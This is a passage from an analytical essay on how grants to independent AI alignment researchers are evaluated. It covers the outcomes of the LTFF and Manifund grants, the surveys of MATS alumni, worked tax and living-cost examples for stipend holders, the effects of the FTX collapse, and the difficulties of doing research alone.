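Sempere judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. He published only two of his assessments, partly because a negative one could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

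One of the grants Sempere evaluated gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment. Miles's average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view. Miles also had other income, including about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the LTFF deserved only part of the credit. Sempere still rated the grant more successful than expected, but acknowledged that its real value depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors.

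Sempere also evaluated a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a community centre in Moscow. Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre going until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

Neither grant paid for alignment research. The same is true of other grants from the period, such as one in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* for a two-year postdoc at Harvard on the psychology of effective altruism. Only three grants in the 2019 round clearly paid for independent alignment research. If all three had failed, or all three had succeeded, Sempere's overall rate would have changed by no more than about 13 percentage points.

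In the discussion after the review, Sempere said that individuals with a research direction had mostly done visibly well. Those who hadn't done visibly well seemed to have had vaguer plans, though he admitted he might be calling the plans vague because they had failed. He counted only one upskilling grant, so his review provides almost no evidence about a type of grant that later became common.

In the review, Sempere observed that applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to have had significantly better results. This supports the LTFF's preference for applicants with a public track record, though that preference also favours people who can afford to work unpaid until they have one.

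The 23 grants are less than 3% of the LTFF's total, which EA Funds puts at 820 or more. The fund also changed a lot after 2019, as several people told Sempere at the time.

### Is half a good result?

Sempere found the 30 to 40% success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean the LTFF was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk.

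The success rate doesn't show how successful the grants were on average, because it ignores the size of each success. Suppose one fund makes ten grants, and nine succeed and are worth 1 unit each. Another fund makes ten grants, and only one succeeds, but it is worth 100 units. The second fund has a 10% success rate but has done about 11 times as much good. Sempere groups grants by how they compared with expectations, so a spectacular success counts the same as a small workshop that went slightly better than planned.

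His groups also don't include one for grants that did harm, so a project that achieved its goal but sped up dangerous AI development would count as a success.

### Valuing the biggest successes

A funder who expects most grants to fail could instead ask whether the biggest successes were worth more than the whole programme cost. Manifund took this approach in 2026, arguing that a few successes can prove the value of its regranting. It asked the AI model Claude to rank all its past regrants, then described the top five and the eighth. These six regrants cost about $740,000, or 14% of what the programme had spent.

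The argument is sound if the value of the successes is known. Manifund's main evidence is the $143,000 that its regrantors gave to start Timaeus. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the research group as a start-up and the grant as an investment:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
2. Resolution, the organization it merged into, received $160 million in 2026. Manifund credits 20% of this, or $32 million, to Timaeus.
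3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. A stake of $143,000 that grew 53-fold would be worth $7.6 million, compared with $5.2 million for the whole regranting programme.

The 20% is a guess. Manifund calls it conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but it also suggests that another founder, Geoffrey Irving, may deserve much of the credit for the grant. At 10%, the stake would be worth $3.8 million. This one grant would cover the cost of the programme only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit.

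The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a start-up sells new shares, each earlier investor owns a smaller part of the company. Timaeus raised money in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and Manifund assumes that it sold the same proportion of itself each year. If it sold 20% each time, the early donors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of their original share. Their stake would then be worth about $3.9 million, less than the programme cost.

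The main problem is that money raised doesn't measure research value, and better assumptions wouldn't fix that. Investors in a company pay for a share of future profits and lose money if they are wrong, while donors to a charity pay its costs. By this measure, a mathematician who solves an important problem on $100,000 a year looks much less successful than a laboratory that raises $160 million and discovers little.

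Later donations aren't fully independent evidence either. *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson's earlier review for Manifund, quotes Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of Timaeus. Hoogland was fairly sure that the first grant had helped the group win money from the SFF and others, because they could see who was backing it and why. If later funders relied partly on the judgement of earlier ones, their donations don't confirm that judgement.

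Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found the later funding anyway, and that the regrant mainly let it start several months sooner. Those months may have been valuable, but in its calculation Manifund credits the first donors with a share of everything that followed.

Identifying the successes afterwards also makes it hard to tell skill from luck. Manifund's regrantors had supported 201 projects by mid-2026, and a few of these would probably have done very well even if the regrantors had picked at random from a pool of reasonable applicants. If the successes were worth more than the whole programme cost, the programme was worth funding even if the regrantors were lucky. But a donor deciding whether to fund the next round needs to know whether the regrantors can repeat those results.

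Richardson's review was more balanced because it included three grants that seemed poor uses of regranting. These were $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI; $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety; and $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy organization. Together they cost almost three times as much as Richardson's three favourites. Austin Chen added that Manifund didn't consider them bad grants. They were mostly large grants to established groups, which other funders could have made just as well.

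Richardson also worried that the Epoch AI grant, which paid for a new test of AI models, might help companies build more capable systems. If so, a successful test could make the grant harmful, though Richardson acknowledged that people disagree about this.

The two sets of favourites provide little evidence about independent alignment researchers. Joseph Bloom is the clearest example of one among Manifund's six, and Bloom's $25,000 was less than 4% of the money those six projects received. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the LTFF's former chair, Asya Bergal, singled out seven grantees as great. Only Vanessa Kosoy was an independent alignment researcher. The others included a prediction market, a forecasting tournament and the MATS programme. Independent researchers may be scarce on these lists partly because success is easier to recognize in an organization that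 has visibly grown.

### Outside evaluations of the LTFF

In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can, an organization that advises donors, rated the LTFF as a whole among the best options for donors. It planned to give the LTFF half the budget of its own new fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. Its researchers thought the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of use for more money, but they criticized its slow responses and its thin records of why it had made each grant.

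This evaluation judged the LTFF's way of working favourably, but it didn't measure results. The researchers averaged about ten working days on each organization they evaluated, including planning and correspondence. They recommended the LTFF partly because they knew of no clearly better option. Giving What We Can and the LTFF were both part of Effective Ventures, a group of charities, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent.

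*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) compared the LTFF with a fund that mostly supports larger organizations. Townsend couldn't tell which would do more good with an extra dollar. He thought the LTFF had more room to improve its processes, but that its grants were more likely to pay for projects that would otherwise go unfunded. He based the second judgment on the kinds of applicants each fund supports, rather than on what happened to people the LTFF turned down.

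Townsend also explained that any fund in this area is hard to evaluate because experts often disagree even about whether a grant is good or bad, few projects produce quick feedback, and the field has no agreed measures of success. Good records make evaluation easier. For one older grant by Longview, the philanthropic adviser that runs the other fund, Townsend found predictions that staff had written beforehand and confirmed that the recipient had met or exceeded them. The LTFF's thin records would make the same check harder.

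In the early years of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of its managers expected to review past grants when the recipients applied again. This would have missed people who gave up and people who did so well that they no longer needed a grant. The managers later considered hiring outside groups to evaluate past grants. But *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's 2026 announcement, contains no review of outcomes.

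The old rating doesn't apply to the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, a new evaluation will probably follow in early 2027, once the fund has made enough grants to review.

### Comparing applicants near the bar

None of these evaluations of funded people and projects shows what the grantees would have done without the money. A grantee who writes three good papers might have written them anyway, on savings or as a PhD student. Another who publishes nothing might still have entered the field because of the grant.

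A better study would compare applicants who scored just above the LTFF's funding bar with those just below it (a regression discontinuity design). When the bar was 2.5, an applicant with an average score of 2.6 got a grant and one with 2.4 didn't. Two such applicants were probably about equally promising, so large differences in what the two groups did later would mostly be due to the money.

Suppose that three years after the funding decisions, 50% of applicants just above the funding bar are doing alignment research, compared with 35% of those just below it. The grants then raised the share by about 15 percentage points. At $40,000 per grant, each additional researcher cost about $267,000. Someone who looked only at the grantees might attribute the full 50% to the grants and put the cost at $80,000.

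Researchers could also ask experts to rate both groups' work without telling them who had received a grant. This would matter for hits-based giving, since a count of people would not reflect one outstanding discovery.

The Long-Term Future Fund's records suit this design in some ways. The fund scored applications most precisely near the bar, where the study needs precision. Some applicants near the bar were also independent alignment researchers. The fictionalized borderline cases that the fund published in late 2024 include a $60,000 stipend for independent research on deception in language models.

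Changes in the LTFF's budget allow a second comparison. Researchers could compare applicants whom the fund rejected or put on hold during its 2023 funding shortage with applicants who had similar scores but applied when the fund had plenty of money. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* describes the shortage. This comparison would be weakened by the fact that the two groups also faced different job markets and had different chances of finding another funder.

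Sample size is a bigger obstacle. Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 35% would take about 170 people on each side of the bar. The LTFF had 878 applications in the year to March 2023. If a tenth of them scored close to the bar, and two-fifths of those were from individuals who wanted to do or learn technical alignment research, there would be about 35 such people a year on both sides combined. Two or three years of data would be enough to detect only a large difference, such as 60% against 30%.

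The managers may also have distorted the comparison. They knew where the bar was when they scored applications, so they could have given applicants they liked just enough points to pass. Applicants at 2.6 would then be better than those at 2.4, at least in the managers' opinion. An unusual number of scores just above the bar, with few just below it, would suggest that this happened. A lottery among borderline applicants would avoid the problem, but managers would have to give up some close decisions.

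Even a large, well-designed study comparing borderline applicants would measure only the value of borderline grants. That is useful to donors, because extra money funds applicants near the bar. But it wouldn't show whether the LTFF was right to support people like Alexander Turner, whom managers may have scored well above the bar. If a few such people produce most of the value, the study would miss it.

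EA Funds would have to share the scores, and rejected applicants would need to agree to a follow-up. The Transformative AI Fund could make this easier by keeping every score from the start and asking for consent on its application form.

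## What do grantees do afterwards?

Most grantees whose later careers are easy to trace now have an employer, often an AI company or an organization they founded. A few still live on grants. People who left the field are harder to find, because funders publicize their successes and those who leave have little reason to write about it.

### Routes out of a grant

Google DeepMind has hired at least two former LTFF grantees. Alexander Turner, who received one of the fund's largest stipends, is a research scientist there, according to MATS's *Alex Turner*. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Grants*, a selection of LTFF grants from the same team, lists $52,000 for Arthur Conmy to do six months of interpretability research with Neel Nanda. Nanda leads DeepMind's interpretability team, so he was well placed to judge Conmy's work. Conmy was working at DeepMind by January 2026, according to The Cognitive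 Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

Manifund reports that Joseph Bloom, who used a $25,000 regrant to release the SAELens library, is now model transparency lead at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI.

Other grantees founded organizations. In October 2023 the Manifund regrantor Joel Becker gave Robert Long $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Long studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration, a subject close to alignment. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a leading AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

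Marius Hobbhahn received $30,103 from the LTFF for nine months of independent research alongside a PhD. He also went through MATS and co-founded Apollo Research, which launched in May 2023 with eight people and now has about forty. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Manifund's regrantors gave Apollo $335,000 in its first year, though Manifund acknowledges that $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the SFF came first. Because several funders can claim part of the credit, adding up their lists of successes would count Apollo several times.

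David Reber went into academia. In 2021 he received $3,273 to extend a theory of AI agents that act conservatively, working with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. Reber soon left the project, and Bergal and colleagues report that the LTFF gave James Bernardi $28,320 to take it over. Later that year, when Reber was doing a PhD in AI at Columbia University, the fund gave him $20,000 to free up time for reading about AI safety and finding mentors.

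Some grantees stayed independent. By the time of his third LTFF grant, Joe Collman had found a new problem with debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Adam Gleave, the manager who assessed the application, worried that Collman had little finished work to show after several years. Gleave gave him the benefit of the doubt because the problems were hard, but planned to put more weight on output next time. John Wentworth was established enough by 2021 that the LTFF paid Aysajan Eziz $45,000 to spend nine months as his apprentice.

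For people on upskilling grants, independent research may be the fallback. A software engineer who writes as Jay had three and a half years of industry experience and almost no background in machine learning when the LTFF agreed to pay 75% of Jay's contractor income. Jay studied for about 20 hours a week, with paid tutoring. After five months, MATS (then called SERI MATS) offered Jay a two-month place in Berkeley. Jay's first choice after that was a job as a research engineer at an alignment organization or on DeepMind's safety team, and the second was another grant for independent interpretability research.

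Bryce Cai, whose transition grant from Coefficient Giving led to a job in biosecurity, is one of the few named people known to have moved away from AI safety. Others are anonymous. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey had applied for AI safety jobs for years, begun to doubt that they could make much difference, and tried short-term grants but found them too stressful. Another worked as a postdoc on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time.

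It can also be hard to tell whether someone has left the field. Ryan Kidd, MATS's chief executive, suggests in comments collected on his forum profile that many rejected applicants would do best to build their skills in a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job. Outsiders can't distinguish a person who follows this advice from one who has quit.

### Following one LTFF round

The cases above are mostly successes that somebody chose to publicize. In principle, following everyone funded in a single round avoids that problem. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report lists nine named and two anonymous recipients of grants to research or study alignment and closely related questions. The table traces the nine named recipients through later LTFF reports, the SFF's grant lists and MATS's profile of Turner.

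| Grantee | 2021 grant | Latest work traced |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner | $30,000 | Research scientist at Google DeepMind (2025) |
| John Wentworth | $35,000 | Own research, on SFF money (2025) |
| David Manheim | $80,000 | Setting up ALTER, an organization in Israel (2021) |
| David Reber | $3,273 | PhD at Columbia (2021) |
| Adam Shimi | $60,000 | Independent research (2021) |
| Amon Elders | $250,000 | Had five PhD offers (2021) |
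| Logan Strohl | $80,000 | Not checked |
| Marc-Everin Carauleanu | $2,491 | Not checked |
| Tegan McCaslin | $80,401 | Not checked |

Recent work is known for only two of the nine, and the other seven have no known position in 2026. This trace used a few public records rather than a full search for each person, so some of the seven may have prominent jobs.

Grant records also over-represent people who come back for more money. At least five of the nine did, and Bergal and colleagues list four of them again by the end of 2021. Repeat grants were much rarer in the 2022–23 count, perhaps because the managers already knew more of the 2021 group.

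Two of the five took a grant in place of a job they would otherwise have accepted. Shimi was looking for a job at an organization, but the pandemic had made one hard to find. Manheim planned to work with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, but it couldn't pay him, so the LTFF offered $70,000 to cover his salary at ALTER.

### What MATS alumni report

No funder has published a survey of independent grantees, so the closest systematic evidence comes from MATS's surveys of its alumni. The newest, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS (2026) gives no response rate and warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer.

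MATS breaks down the answers of 106 respondents from its fourth cohort onwards. About 64% had published something since the programme and 46% had received funding. In the fourth and fifth cohorts, 18 of 20 people had received funding, compared with 7 of 33 in the eighth. Newer alumni had had less time to win a grant, and more of them may have gone straight into jobs.

The employment figures are less useful. In the most recent group, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company. That would put almost everyone in both categories, so the categories must overlap heavily or contain mistakes.

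The 2024 survey is smaller but easier to interpret, because MATS published its response rate. It had 72 respondents, or 46% of alumni from the first four programmes.

- 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, which means keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned.
- 29% did alignment research independently.
- 1.4%, or one person, worked on making AI more capable.

78% of respondents still worked on alignment. The share among everyone surveyed was between about 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply still worked on alignment, and about 90%, if all of them did.

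MATS carried out another follow-up in December 2024, within five months of a funded extension to the programme. A third of participants were independent, 22% were doing PhDs, 6% worked at technical safety organizations and 17% had no job yet. For many of them, independent research seems to have come between training and employment. MATS now reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, a figure that could include people living on grants.

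MATS alumni probably do better in the job market than grantees who never had a mentor. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, a success rate of 5–6%, compared with 19–37% at the LTFF. Those who get in also receive much more help. In autumn 2026 MATS offered $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Asked in the 2025 survey how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Someone studying alone can improve their skills but will find it much harder to get such a reference.

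Many MATS participants also applied to the LTFF, so MATS may be partly responsible when an LTFF grantee gets a good job.

### Would they have got there anyway?

Grants go to people who already look likely to succeed. Becker wanted to fund Long because Long was one of the world's top experts on AI consciousness, had strong links to leading AI companies and had experiments almost ready to start. These good reasons to make a grant are also reasons to think that Long would soon have found support elsewhere.

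*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes and found that none had published results for a comparison group, such as applicants it had narrowly rejected. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have reached alignment research anyway. MATS also asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they might have done otherwise, allowing more than one answer; 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% chose a technology job outside alignment.

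Thomas-Walters adds a second condition, which funders rarely consider. A new hire makes the field larger only if the employer could not have found someone equally good. Many junior hires probably do not meet this condition. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows from research programmes in 2026 alone, while Kidd puts the whole AI safety field at only 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. By this test, Long's career is better evidence for grants than Conmy's, because DeepMind had other candidates, whereas no one else was waiting to found Eleos.

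Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, which matters a lot if very powerful AI is only a few years away. In the 2024 survey, 14% of alumni thought MATS had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and another 10% by more than six. The same argument applies to stipends, but as with Cai's grant, it means the funder can take credit for months of work rather than a whole career.

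It is also unclear which applicants benefit most. Thomas-Walters expects the most impressive ones to gain least, because they would have entered the field anyway. Even if they would have, a few extra months of work from an exceptional researcher could be worth more than several years from an average one, so a funder can't conclude that it should prefer borderline applicants.

### Is a job at an AI company a success?

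Career surveys usually count a job on an AI company's safety team as alignment work. In MATS's 2024 survey, people in these jobs generally listed themselves as working on alignment or control, the same category as staff at nonprofits. When a reader asked for a separate figure for companies, MATS replied that it was still working out where each person had gone.

The practical case for these jobs is strong because they offer a salary, colleagues, computing power and access to models that outsiders can't study closely. One survey respondent was pausing a PhD to join Anthropic and hoped to do alignment work that would inform safety policies there and elsewhere, gain experience with frontier models, and save some money.

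In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund argued for keeping some researchers outside AI companies. These companies already paid for a large fraction of technical safety work and had a lot of influence over how people discussed the risks. Outside researchers might be more willing to disagree with a company's prevailing views or point out irresponsible behaviour. On this view, a grantee who joins a company may do better research but be less willing to criticise the company publicly.

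Grantees may lose some of their independence before they change jobs. The LTFF acknowledged that people who hope to work for a company may become less inclined to criticize it. Many grantees are in this position, partly because of the LTFF. Although the fund wanted independent voices, it presented its grants to MATS participants as a way to do useful research and build a track record while they applied for jobs.

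Living on grants does not remove the companies' influence either. The LTFF warned that many large funders had investments in AI companies or close social ties to their leaders, and the new money mentioned in its closure announcement comes from AI company employees. A researcher paid from that money does not report to anyone at the company, but may still hesitate to criticize the source of their next grant.

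When a company hires a grantee, how much the public loses depends on what the grantee was working on. Turner and Conmy had grants to study how models work, and a company can give them better models to study. Both have mentored MATS participants, so newcomers can still learn from them. The public would lose more if a company hired someone who investigates its safety promises, because an employee can't easily publish that kind of work.

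Government jobs avoid part of this problem. The LTFF hoped in 2024 that within three to five years governments would hire their own experts, run their own studies and act as a check on AI companies. Bloom's job at the AI Security Institute is close to what the fund hoped for.

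## How secure is a living made from grants?

Grantees usually have less security than employees on the same income, because they pay for their own insurance and pensions and their funding ends on a fixed date. Bergal and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the LTFF offered no health insurance or office space, and less financial security than many full-time jobs, but expected grantees to work about as hard as they would at an organization.

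In *Grantees* (Wagner, 2022), Jackson Wagner called a friend's suggestion of becoming a full-time, grant-funded researcher enticing but "somewhat insane", and asked people who lived this way how they managed. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains could inform alignment, gave one of the more reassuring answers. He had kept his old job until his first one-year grant was final, and each renewal had come well before the previous grant ran out. He argued that winning a grant one year is strong evidence that you can win another the next, unless funding for the whole field gets worse. Writing in August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed, he thought that was unlikely in the near future.

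### What an employer would have paid for

American employees pay 7.65% of their wages towards Social Security and Medicare, and their employers pay the same again. Self-employed people pay both halves, a total of 15.3%, though most of this applies only to the first $184,500 of earnings (Paychex, 2026). They can deduct half of the tax from their taxable income (ThinkAdvisor, 2024). Byrnes still found a grant considerably worse than the same amount in wages, even before counting lost benefits. He bought his own health plan and disability insurance and paid into his own retirement accounts.

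Another commenter pointed out that American contractors normally can't claim unemployment insurance. Grantees also have no employer to give them paid parental leave. Foreign researchers may also have trouble getting a visa, because many work visas, including the American H-1B, require a sponsoring employer, and a charity that pays a stipend isn't one.

Taxes on grants vary a lot between countries. EA Funds told grantees in *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* that many countries treat a living stipend as self-employment income, and invited them to include the cost of a tax adviser in their applications. An LTFF grantee in Brazil hired a tax lawyer, who concluded that the grant was exempt, like an academic scholarship. Linda Linsefors reported a similar exemption in Sweden for grants paid as a lump sum. Jay, the software engineer whose upskilling grant led to a place at MATS,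 found that Australia's exemption covers only full-time students.

### A $40,000 stipend in the United States

In October 2022 the LTFF gave Jeremy Gillen $40,000 to spend six months continuing research he had started at MATS. Suppose a single person in Texas, which has no state income tax, receives the same amount for July to December 2026 and has no other income that year. The living costs below are assumptions.

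| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stipend | $40,000 |
| Self-employment tax | −$5,652 |
| Federal income tax | −$1,775 |
| Health insurance, $250 a month after subsidy | −$1,500 |
| Rent and utilities, $1,700 a month | −$10,200 |
| Food, transport and everything else, $1,650 a month | −$9,900 |
| **Left at the end of December** | **$10,973** |
| Two more months at the same cost | −$7,200 |
| **Left at the end of February** | **$3,773** |

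Self-employment tax is 15.3% of 92.35% of the stipend. For income tax, the researcher subtracts half of that tax and the $16,100 standard deduction listed in the IRS's *Publication 505* from the stipend, then deducts 20% of the remainder for business income. The remaining $16,859 is taxed at 10% on the first $12,400 and 12% on the rest.

This researcher can get through a two-month delay in renewal only by saving nothing for retirement. A $4,000 pension contribution would use up all the money left in February. Someone who spends $5,000 a month would be about $7,400 short by then, roughly the amount of the tax bill. No employer withholds this tax, so grantees have to set the money aside, and the IRS may charge a penalty if they pay too little during the year.

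The example is also fairly generous. The median six-month stipend in the LTFF's 2022–23 list was $29,000. With the same living costs, a researcher on that stipend would have about $2,400 left after six months, enough for 20 more days.

An employee with $40,000 in wages would keep only about $1,750 more after federal tax than a researcher with a $40,000 grant. The extra tax is therefore a smaller problem than a two-month gap in funding or the loss of an employer's health plan. Health costs can also jump if the grant is renewed. A second $40,000 in the same calendar year would put the researcher's income above four times the federal poverty line, or about $62,600. Since 2026, people above that line get no health insurance subsidy and must repay any they received in advance.

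### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund, financed mainly by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched in February 2022 and had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June. Its regrantors supported many independent AI safety researchers. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and the fund's staff resigned at about the same time. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reports their warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

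Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, expecting a $158,000 grant from the fund, but the money never came. According to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023), Kettnaker's college allowed until January 31 to find another source, and Kettnaker left the next day. Unlike a PhD student, someone working alone had no institution that could hold a place open.

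People who had already received money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company can reclaim some past payments and share them among its creditors. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained the rules in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). Payments from the 90 days before the bankruptcy were the easiest to reclaim, and the counsel thought FTX's administrators would probably ask for at least part of them back. The administrators could also pursue payments up to two years old, even from people who had done nothing wrong, but those claims were harder to prove. Some grantees needed to know immediately whether they could pay their rent, but nobody could tell them.

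FTX grantees were unsure for two years whether they would have to return their money. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month, without naming the Future Fund. By April one lawyer had heard from about a dozen grantees with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million each, none of whom had received a formal demand. Molly reported in *FTX Examiner Report* that a small law firm was still pursuing minor claims for FTX in 2024. The deadline for new claims passed that November. A grantee in New Zealand, commenting on *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, noted that local law might allow six years, but thought a claim unlikely.

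Elizabeth, a freelance researcher who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, had received $33,000 in grant money and spent four-fifths of it when FTX collapsed. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, she describes waiting for a demand to repay it, which never clearly came. She later tried to return the unspent money, got no reply, and planned to give it to a food charity. She could stop the project easily because she had savings and other clients. Another grantee she knew had quit a job and moved countries, assuming the money would continue, and had to pay to move back.

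Other funders responded quickly. Two days after the bankruptcy, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) offered bridge funding of less than $10,000 to people in a personal financial crisis. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees whose money had never arrived, and from those who wanted to set their grant money aside for FTX's creditors. It eventually gave individuals $753,162 for career transitions. But it also announced that it would raise its funding bar, so people who had lost one funder were applying to others that had become stricter.

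### The LTFF's 2023 hold

The LTFF's own shortage followed within months. On July 3, 2023, it had $993,000 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met its standard for funding, leaving those applicants with no money and no date by which they would get it.

Some applicants apparently didn't know about the hold. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 report, one reader described an applicant who had heard nothing about it and suspected it applied to them. Another commenter had applied at the end of April, sent two emails over four months and received no reply. A fund manager apologized for missing the emails and said the commenter should have just received an explanation.

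The shortage eased fairly soon. Zhang and Parikh, posting as Linch and calebp (2023), reported in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that by September 13 the LTFF had about $3.3 million more, including matching money from Open Philanthropy. This was enough to relieve the worst of the shortage for about six months. Bergal had expected to make several of the delayed grants after the fundraising, but a person with three months of savings might already have taken a job.

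### Waiting for an answer

Filling in the form is a small part of the unpaid work of applying for a grant. Jay found the application fairly painless but agonized for days over how much to ask for, then published the full request so that others wouldn't have to.

Waiting for a decision can cost applicants income, and the LTFF's median response time of 29 days doesn't show how long the slowest decisions take. A psychotherapist who applied to a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, stopped taking new clients to keep time free in case the grant came through. The fund expected to decide by the applicant's deadline of November 24 but missed it, and Parikh apologized on December 5. The wait would have done less harm if the fund had set a date a few weeks later and kept to it.

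Approved grants aren't always paid immediately, either. The LTFF listed Alexander Turner's $220,000 stipend as an April 2023 grant but hadn't paid it when the managers wrote their report that summer, and they didn't explain why.

EA Funds has accepted that it was much slower than it would have liked. It replied in the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* that other grantmakers were as slow or slower. That is a fair defence against being singled out, but it doesn't help applicants, who still have to pay rent while they wait.

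The newer options may not be faster. Lightcone Commons plans a round about every three months, and its first round allowed two months between the application deadline and the recommendations. If later rounds take as long, someone who just misses a deadline could wait five months for a decision. A researcher on a six-month stipend would have to apply for the next stipend almost immediately. Grants between rounds could shorten the wait for people an evaluator already knows. EA Funds warned that the Transformative AI Fund would also respond more slowly in its first few months.

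### Why funders keep grants short

Linchuan Zhang, speaking for himself rather than the LTFF, thought Byrnes was too optimistic about renewals for people on their first grant. A funder may pay someone to try a new field even if there is only a 20% chance that they will be amazing at it. Most such people shouldn't expect a renewal, and Zhang strongly encouraged anyone on a three-month or one-year grant not to assume it is as secure as an ordinary job.

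This is a good argument for the funder. Suppose one newcomer in five turns out to be excellent, and funding one person for six months costs $40,000. Trying out five people and then supporting the best one for another 18 months costs $320,000. Promising all five two years would cost $800,000. Short grants also let a researcher who dislikes the work leave without breaking a long commitment. Zhang thought most researchers would have good options elsewhere, because their skills tended to be lucrative.

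But the savings depend on recognizing the excellent researcher after six months. That may be realistic for an experiment on a language model, but it is much harder for a mathematical theory that might take three years to produce its first important result. If funders take two months to decide on a renewal, the researcher has only about four months of work to show, and so has a strong reason to choose a project that will look finished by then. When the LTFF gave Joe Collman his third grant, it warned him that output would count for more next time.

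The pressure can also be useful. Jay had planned to keep studying reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but switched to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, after seeing the field move towards them. The switch helped Jay get into MATS. Following demand is often sensible for someone learning the field, but it defeats much of the purpose of paying someone to pursue an idea that established groups have missed.

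EA Funds acknowledges the risk that researchers will leave for a PhD or a secure job. Those with children or no savings have the most reason to leave, so short grants probably select for people who can afford a gap in income as well as for people who are good at research. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

### Longer grants and money for leaving

The LTFF made some longer grants, including $209,501 to John Burden for two years of technical safety research and a two-year stipend for Vanessa Kosoy. These were exceptions, and mostly went to people who already had a track record. A fiscal sponsor can handle a researcher's payroll, but the employer's share of the taxes presumably still comes out of the grant.

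An exit grant would pay someone for a month or two after a funder decides not to renew, while they look for work. None of the main funders appears to offer exit grants routinely. The closest examples are Open Philanthropy's payments after FTX collapsed and a few LTFF grants for people between positions, such as $12,000 for two months' living expenses before a job at an American think tank. The LTFF's closure announcement included no exit payments for people already on stipends.

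Such payments would be fairly cheap. In the example with five newcomers, two months' pay for each of the four whose grants weren't renewed would add about $53,000, or 17%, to the $320,000 cost. Funders could also give notice by deciding on renewals two months before a stipend ends. That would make little difference on a year-long grant, but on a six-month grant they would have to judge the researcher on four months of work.

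## What does working alone do to the research, and who checks it?

People who have worked alone often say that a major drawback is getting less criticism, and getting it later. A researcher on a six-month grant could spend two months on a bad idea when a supervisor at a university or company might have spotted the problem in the first week. Nearly all the evidence is testimony, though, and nobody seems to have compared similar researchers working with and without colleagues.

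### How solo projects go wrong

*Some advice on independent research*, which a PhD student wrote after about a year of independent research on the side, describes how a typical project goes. A funder with general knowledge of alignment finds the proposal plausible and approves it. The researcher makes some early progress, runs into obstacles and cuts the project down. The smaller version is still too ambitious, so they narrow it to one question. As the grant runs out, they publish an unfinished answer, get a few kind comments, feel dissatisfied and move on.

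Experienced researchers can often predict a project's obstacles, but someone working alone has to seek out their advice. John Wentworth warned newcomers that experienced researchers ignore most forum posts they don't find promising, because there are too many to read and explaining what is wrong with a post takes a lot of work. They are much more likely to answer a direct request. *Some advice on independent research* recommends sending a two- or three-page plan to someone more senior before starting, and asking whether the project is worthwhile and realistic. Waiting too long to send the plan wastes time, but sending it too early brings criticism the researcher could have thought of without help.

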